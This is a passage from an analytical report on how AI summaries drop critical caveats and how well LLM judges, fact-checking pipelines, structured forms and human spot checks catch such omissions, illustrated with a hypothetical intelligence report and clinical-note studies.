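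The tasks in the table are too different to rank strictly, but readers can find omissions if they have the source, know what to expect or can see a break in the text. The commander has only the 60-word summary, can't predict the infrared images and sees seven claims with no visible break between them. A catch rate from any of these studies would therefore probably overestimate how often the commander would notice an omission.

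Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice an omission when the text still mentions the same fact elsewhere. That gap matters for intelligence summaries because a leftover phrase such as "suspected launchers" could make readers feel they already know about the doubts.

### How many omissions go unnoticed

The chance that a reader loses a critical caveat without noticing depends on how often the model omits it, how often the reader opens the source and how often a reader who does so notices the gap:

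unnoticed loss = omission rate × (1 − opening rate × noticing rate)

Suppose the model omits a critical caveat 5 percent of the time, the reader opens the source 20 percent of the time, and a reader who opens it notices the gap 60 percent of the time. All three figures are invented. The result is

0.05 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.044, or 4.4 percent

Out of 1,000 critical caveats, the model omits 50. Readers open the source in 10 of those cases and notice the gap in 6, so 44 caveats disappear without anyone knowing. The next table changes one figure at a time:

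| Change | Unnoticed loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.4% |
| Readers who open the source notice every gap | 4.0% |
| Readers open the source 40 percent of the time | 3.8% |
| The model omits 2.5 percent of critical caveats | 2.2% |
| Readers always open the source | 2.0% |

The omission rate matters most in this example, because halving it halves the loss, while doubling the opening rate cuts the loss by only about a seventh. Opening every source would help slightly more than halving the omission rate, but it would take two hours each time for reports as long as the one on Norland. Training readers to spot gaps achieves little while they leave four out of five reports unopened.

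The assumed noticing rate of 60 percent is a little above what Bedi and colleagues measured under favourable conditions. The opening rate is harder to judge. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens, and that published evidence establishes neither. Studies of scribes in use have focused on time saved and doctors' workload. An agency could measure its own opening rate from records of which reports people open after reading a summary.

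An evaluation should separately measure how often readers open the full report when the summary omits a caveat, because the omission itself may discourage checking. The 60-word summary leaves out "Confidence is low because the main source had no direct access," which would have given the commander a reason to open the report. If readers open only 5 percent of the reports whose summaries omit a critical caveat, the unnoticed loss rises from 4.4 to 4.85 percent, close to the maximum of 5.

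The example also shows how readers can come to trust the tool too much. They notice 6 omissions in 1,000 caveats, so the omission rate appears to be 0.6 percent, about an eighth of the true rate. If they conclude that they don't need to check, they will notice even fewer omissions and the tool will seem even better.

A better model can lead careful readers to miss more critical caveats. Suppose an officer opens every report and notices 90 percent of the gaps in the summaries. With a model that omits 5 percent of critical caveats, the officer misses 0.5 percent of them. The agency then installs a model that omits only 1 percent, and the officer, impressed by it, stops opening the reports. The officer now misses 1 percent, twice as many as before, but saves a great deal of time. A reader who opened only one report in five does better with the new model, missing at most 1 percent instead of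 4.4 percent, even without ever opening a report again.

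## Ways to find and prevent omissions

Readers who seldom open the full report need software that finds omissions, or summaries whose layout makes gaps easier to see. The usual software check is an LLM judge, which is cheap enough to run on every summary and catches many false statements but is poor at detecting omissions.

### Nothing to check

A judge asked whether anything important is missing has the same difficulty as the commander, because nothing in the 60-word summary points to page 31. It has to read the report's roughly 1,500 sentences, decide which ones the commander needs, and look for each of those in the summary.

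Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much easier version of the task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 texts were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. The models didn't have to judge what was important, and a simple program could have solved every case by comparing the two versions.

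The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the listed lines that really were missing) with recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI tests easier to repeat, later ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4. Its result is in the last row of the table, which gives F1 scores in percent:

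| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 81.1 |

The models found additions far more easily than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted text from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86 percent on the code. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to find one caveat dropped from an otherwise good summary.

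The researchers suspect that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no token for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in place of each deleted line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1 percent. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers, which real summaries don't have, also show where each gap is, and that would help any reader.

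Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the benchmark from *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* suggest that newer models can find deleted lines in simple texts. On code, it found 99.9 percent of the missing lines, but only 29 percent of the lines it listed were actually missing. The set-up also mattered, since the model averaged only 74.0 percent with more general instructions, and the researchers had to rerun the test in smaller batches after the first attempt failed on long inputs. Models from 2025 still lead the rankings on the benchmark's website, and no scores for this autumn's leading models appear to be public.

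Models that review other kinds of work have the same weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. The models reported wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their reporting rate was 30 percentage points above their false-alarm rate for wrongly included answers but only 9 points above it for missing ones, and that 9-point margin could be due to chance.

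Even the largest judge tested in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model with 26 billion parameters, usually missed omissions. It flagged 29.3 percent of worked solutions that contained an invented fact, but only 4.7 percent of those that lacked a required step. Passing an incomplete solution was sometimes defensible because a reader could infer the missing step from the rest of it, but the commander can't infer the infrared images from the rest of the summary.

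### Clinical notes with one planted error

Fox and colleagues tested judges on missing facts instead of missing lines. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error was the omission of a fact established in the consultation in 298 pairs, and an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main results exclude five omission pairs because the researchers had used those consultations to develop one of the prompts.

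The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model without reasoning.

For each pair, the researchers checked whether the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed a similar gap when the researchers reran them on a Gemini model.

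In practice nobody has a complete version of the note to compare against, so a judge must flag or pass each note on its own. The design that did best on paired omissions flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones. One of the yes-or-no designs flagged 42.3 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1 percent of the complete ones. Neither design would help much in deciding which summaries to check.

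Changes to the prompt mostly raised or lowered the detection and false-alarm rates together. One partial exception was a judge whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4 to 25.6 percent, while false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent. That false-alarm rate is still high for a check that misses about three-quarters of the omissions.

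### List the facts, then check each one

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the one open question with many closed ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model reads the source, without seeing the summary, and lists the important facts.
2. A model removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades the importance of each remaining fact against a written rubric.
3. A model looks for each fact in the summary and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
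4. The software flags the summary if any critical fact is absent.

For the launcher report, the list from step 1 might include "infrared images suggest that the launchers are decoys". In step 3 the model only has to check whether the 60-word summary contains that fact, and the summary clearly doesn't.

The pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes that had an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete notes. It flagged 39.7 percent of the omissions graded as critical in the benchmark. Each flag names the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to look up.

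A cheaper version puts the listing and checking into one prompt and lets the model reason before it answers. This single call flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission, including 58.9 percent of the critical omissions, and 6.2 percent of the complete notes. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, so the reviewer has to work out what is missing. The reasoning is essential. On a smaller set of notes, the same prompt without it flagged 10.3 percent of those with an omission and 9.6 percent of the complete ones.

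Suppose that an agency checks 1,000 summaries and that 100 of them omit something important. The 100 is an invented figure. At the rates that Fox and colleagues measured, the checks would turn out like this:

| Result | Ordinary judge | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission flagged | 8 | 25 | 37 |
| Complete summaries flagged | 59 | 24 | 56 |
| Summaries with an omission passed | 92 | 75 | 63 |
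| Share of passed summaries with an omission | 9.8% | 7.9% | 7.0% |

Half of the pipeline's flags would be correct, so they are worth a reviewer's time. A pass is much less useful, since even a pass from the single call lowers the chance of an omission only from 10 to 7 percent. Readers who take a pass as proof that a summary is complete may also open even fewer reports.

The list of facts explains only about a third of the improvement. Giving the list to an ordinary judge, while still asking for one overall score, raised its result on paired omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. Extra reasoning raised the ordinary judge's result to only 0.67.

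The number of omissions caught also depends on how the software uses the verdicts. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a note's percentage. On the smaller set of notes, a cut-off based on that percentage caught 7.6 percent of the notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6 percent with the same rate of false alarms.

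The pipeline's coverage score, however, was worse than all eight ordinary designs at detecting added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't make a summary less complete. An agency would therefore have to run a faithfulness check as well.

### What defeats both methods

In 57 of the omission pairs, the researchers deleted a fact's main statement but left another clear mention elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single call flagged four (7 percent), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

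An omission can mislead a reader even when the missing detail appears elsewhere in the summary. In 55 of the 61 cases that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A reader who went through the whole note would often find it. But if a two-page summary of the launcher report dropped "low confidence" from its opening paragraph and kept it in a note about sources at the end, a commander who read only the opening would be misled. Both methods would probably pass that summary.

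Both methods also raised many more false alarms on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from commercial scribes, including 174 in which their earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The pipeline flagged 22.4 percent of those 174, and the single call flagged 44.2 percent. Real notes leave out many small things, whereas each test note lacked one. With a stricter threshold, the single call caught 32.2 percent of the notes with a known omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. When the pipeline correctly flagged a real note, it usually named the omission that the audit had found, doing so in 34 of 45 notes.

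A 60-word summary would make this problem worse, because it omits almost every fact in the report. Suppose the launcher report contains 1,000 facts, ten of them critical to the commander. If the grading model wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 990 as critical, it adds about ten false ones to the list. No 60-word summary could include everything on the list, so the checker would flag every summary. For very short summaries, the checker's success depends mainly on how well the model grades importance.

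### Agreeing on what matters

When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a rubric, they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. The rubric probably explains much of the increase, but the second test also used a different pair of models and more facts.

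Consistent grades can still be too severe. A physician re-graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical and at first agreed about only one. After reviewing them again with more context, the physician agreed about six and considered all ten medically relevant. An agency's rubric would have to be specific to the reader. For the commander, it might define a critical fact as one that could change whether aircraft fly into Tarn.

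That physician is one of the study's authors, and so is the clinician who sided with the pipeline in all ten disputed notes under review. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, lists an address at Composo, a company, and one of the study's judges comes from the team's own production evaluations. The team therefore has a commercial interest in AI checking. It did report that its own judge performed close to chance on omissions, and it released the notes, prompts and verdicts for others to test. Outside clinicians haven't yet confirmed that they would object to the planted omissions.

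### Changing the source

The method in *COVERAGE-TRACE* changes a fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely, rather than asking a model whether the fact is missing.

A language model can assign a probability to every token of a text that already exists. Let ℓ(S | X) be the average logarithm of those probabilities for summary S when the model has been given source X. If X′ is the same source with one fact changed, then

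effect of the fact = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The effect should be close to zero if the summary omits the fact and large if it contains the fact, because the summary then no longer fits the altered source.

Suppose someone edits page 31 so that the launchers are much warmer than the ground, as real launchers with crews would be. The 40-word summary mentions decoys, so its average might fall from −2.0 to −2.3, an effect of 0.3. The 60-word summary doesn't mention them, so its average might fall only from −2.0 to −2.01, an effect of 0.01. These values are invented, but they show the kind of difference between effects that the method is designed to detect.

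The researchers tested it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one containing a particular fact and the other omitting it. In 24 pairs the fact was a qualification, which is close to a caveat. They tried up to three replacements for each fact and averaged the effects. With four open models, the method's AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

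The score depended on using the right fact, since AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers mismatched the facts and the changes. But it also depended on wording, because rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning could make a summary less likely too. After the researchers subtracted that effect, AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. A summary's score may therefore depend more on whether it repeats the source's words than on whether it conveys their meaning.

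The method also can't identify which facts to test. Someone must already know that page 31 matters, and they could more simply read the summary to check whether it includes the images. The test used excerpts of at most 3,500 characters, about 2 percent of the length of the launcher report, and changing one sentence might have a much smaller effect in a 60-page report. The method looks more useful for comparing summarising tools on old reports with known caveats than for checking a summary of a new report.

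### Learning from past summaries

Lin and colleagues designed OmitEHR to learn which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. They collected records from 5,000 hospital stays, containing 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician had stated it directly in the summary, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model was then trained to predict, from a sentence and its context, whether a clinician would have included it.

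OmitEHR ranks every sentence in a new patient's record and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and any that the summary doesn't cover are possible omissions. The process took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model judge the importance of every sentence.

OmitEHR also gave better suggestions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of its top ten suggestions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. The clinicians didn't know which method had produced each suggestion. But on average, both clinicians rejected more than four of OmitEHR's ten suggestions, so a reviewer would still have to sort through them.

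Intelligence agencies could train a model on their archives, which contain decades of long reports with key judgments at the front. The model could learn which sentences in the body of a report tend to appear in the key judgments, but it would also learn the writers' bad habits. From documents like the 2002 estimate on Iraq, it could learn to leave doubts in the body out of the key judgments. If analysts usually left dissents out, it might also rate an important dissent as unimportant. Labels from commanders who had to act on old reports would be a better guide, though they would take much longer to collect.

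### Layouts that make gaps visible

An agency can also try to prevent omissions before any checker runs. General requests for accuracy are a weak tool, since they made overgeneralisation more common in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, and even specific requests to preserve certainty left many hedges changed. The designs in the table rely on structure or a separate task instead:

| Design | Public evidence | What it should catch in the launcher report | What it could miss |
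|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Similar formats helped with short notes and parliamentary debates | Likelihood, confidence, weak source, dissent | The decoys, unless contrary evidence has its own field |
| Key judgments copied word for word | No known test | Likelihood and confidence | The decoys, weak source and dissent |
| Links to source pages | No known test on omissions | Nothing directly | All five |
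| Separate search for contrary evidence | Used to grade finished reports, not to prevent omissions | The decoys, the dissent and probably the weak source | Likelihood and confidence |
| Human spot checks | Specialists checked every summary in the asylum trial | Any of the five, if a reviewer checks this summary and notices | Everything in summaries that nobody checks |

**Required fields.** ICD 203 already names most of what a summary should preserve, so an agency could turn its requirements into a form:

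| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgment | Norland has moved twelve air-defence launchers to Vell |
| Likelihood | Probably (55–80%) |
| Confidence | Low |
| Main source | Secondhand; never saw the launchers (page 44) |
| Dissent | One agency: the launchers never left their home base (page 52) |
| Evidence against | Infrared images suggest decoys (page 31) |

The form uses 43 words, including labels, and has room for all five qualifications that the 60-word summary lost. A blank field is easy to see without opening the report, and ordinary software can stop an incomplete form from being sent. The software can also reject "may" in the likelihood field, because the word isn't on the ICD 203 scale.

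The form's weakness is that a model may write "none" in the dissent field because it overlooked the dissent on page 52. That could mislead the commander more than a summary that didn't mention dissents at all. But a checker can test "none" by asking whether any agency disagrees with the judgment, which is a much narrower question than whether anything is missing. Nobody appears to have tested a form like this on intelligence reports. Because Kwon's results for disputed claims were weak, an agency should test the dissent field with particular care.

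**Copying the key judgments.** If software copies the key judgments word for word, a model can't change "probably" to "has". The judgment about Vell and the statement of low confidence would take about 22 words of a 60-word summary, leaving 38 for everything else. This is probably the simplest way to protect hedges, but it works only for what the analysts put at the front. It would have repeated the unqualified claims in the 2002 key judgments. Key judgments can also be much longer than 60 words, in which case an agency would again have to choose what to leave out.

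**Links to source pages.** Links save readers time, but a link from the claim about Vell to page 1 would only confirm that the analysts made that claim. An agency could instead require links to the evidence behind each judgment, which would send a reader to pages 31 and 44. Software could also list the pages that the summary doesn't link to, but for a 60-word summary that list would include nearly the whole report.

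A model given the full report and its main judgment, but not the summary, could list any dissents, evidence against the judgment, and weaknesses in the judgment's sources, with page numbers. If the software splits the report into parts, each part needs a copy of the main judgment.

Singha Roy and colleagues used a similar search to grade research reports, but they didn't test whether it prevents omissions. The main risk is that the commander will give a trivial objection the same weight as the evidence of decoys, since a thorough search can find something against almost any judgment. An agency could ask for at most three points, ranked by how much they would change the judgment, and test the ranking on old reports.

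**Human spot checks.** A person who compares a sample of summaries with the full reports can estimate how often the tool omits a critical caveat. Small samples are less reassuring than they look, because reviewers miss omissions too. If a share p of summaries has a critical omission and a reviewer notices it with probability d, then

chance of finding nothing in n checks = (1 − p × d)^n

Suppose 5 percent of summaries have a critical omission and reviewers notice half of them, about the rate Bedi and colleagues measured. An agency that checks 50 summaries has a 28 percent chance of finding no omissions. Checking 100 would lower that chance to 8 percent, but would take 200 hours at two hours per report.

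Random checks don't help a commander whose summary wasn't checked, so someone should read the full report before a decision that would be hard to reverse, even if the software hasn't flagged the summary.

Staff can test an automated checker with less effort by taking summaries that experts consider complete, deleting a known caveat from each and counting how many of the deletions the checker finds. They should also run it on the complete versions to count false alarms. Chen and colleagues ran a comparable trial on software tests written by models, and discarded any test that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut the rate of wrongful rejections from 58–92 percent to 5 percent or less, but only 5 to 39 percent of the sets of tests survived. An agency that tries this with omission checkers should expect to reject many of the checkers.
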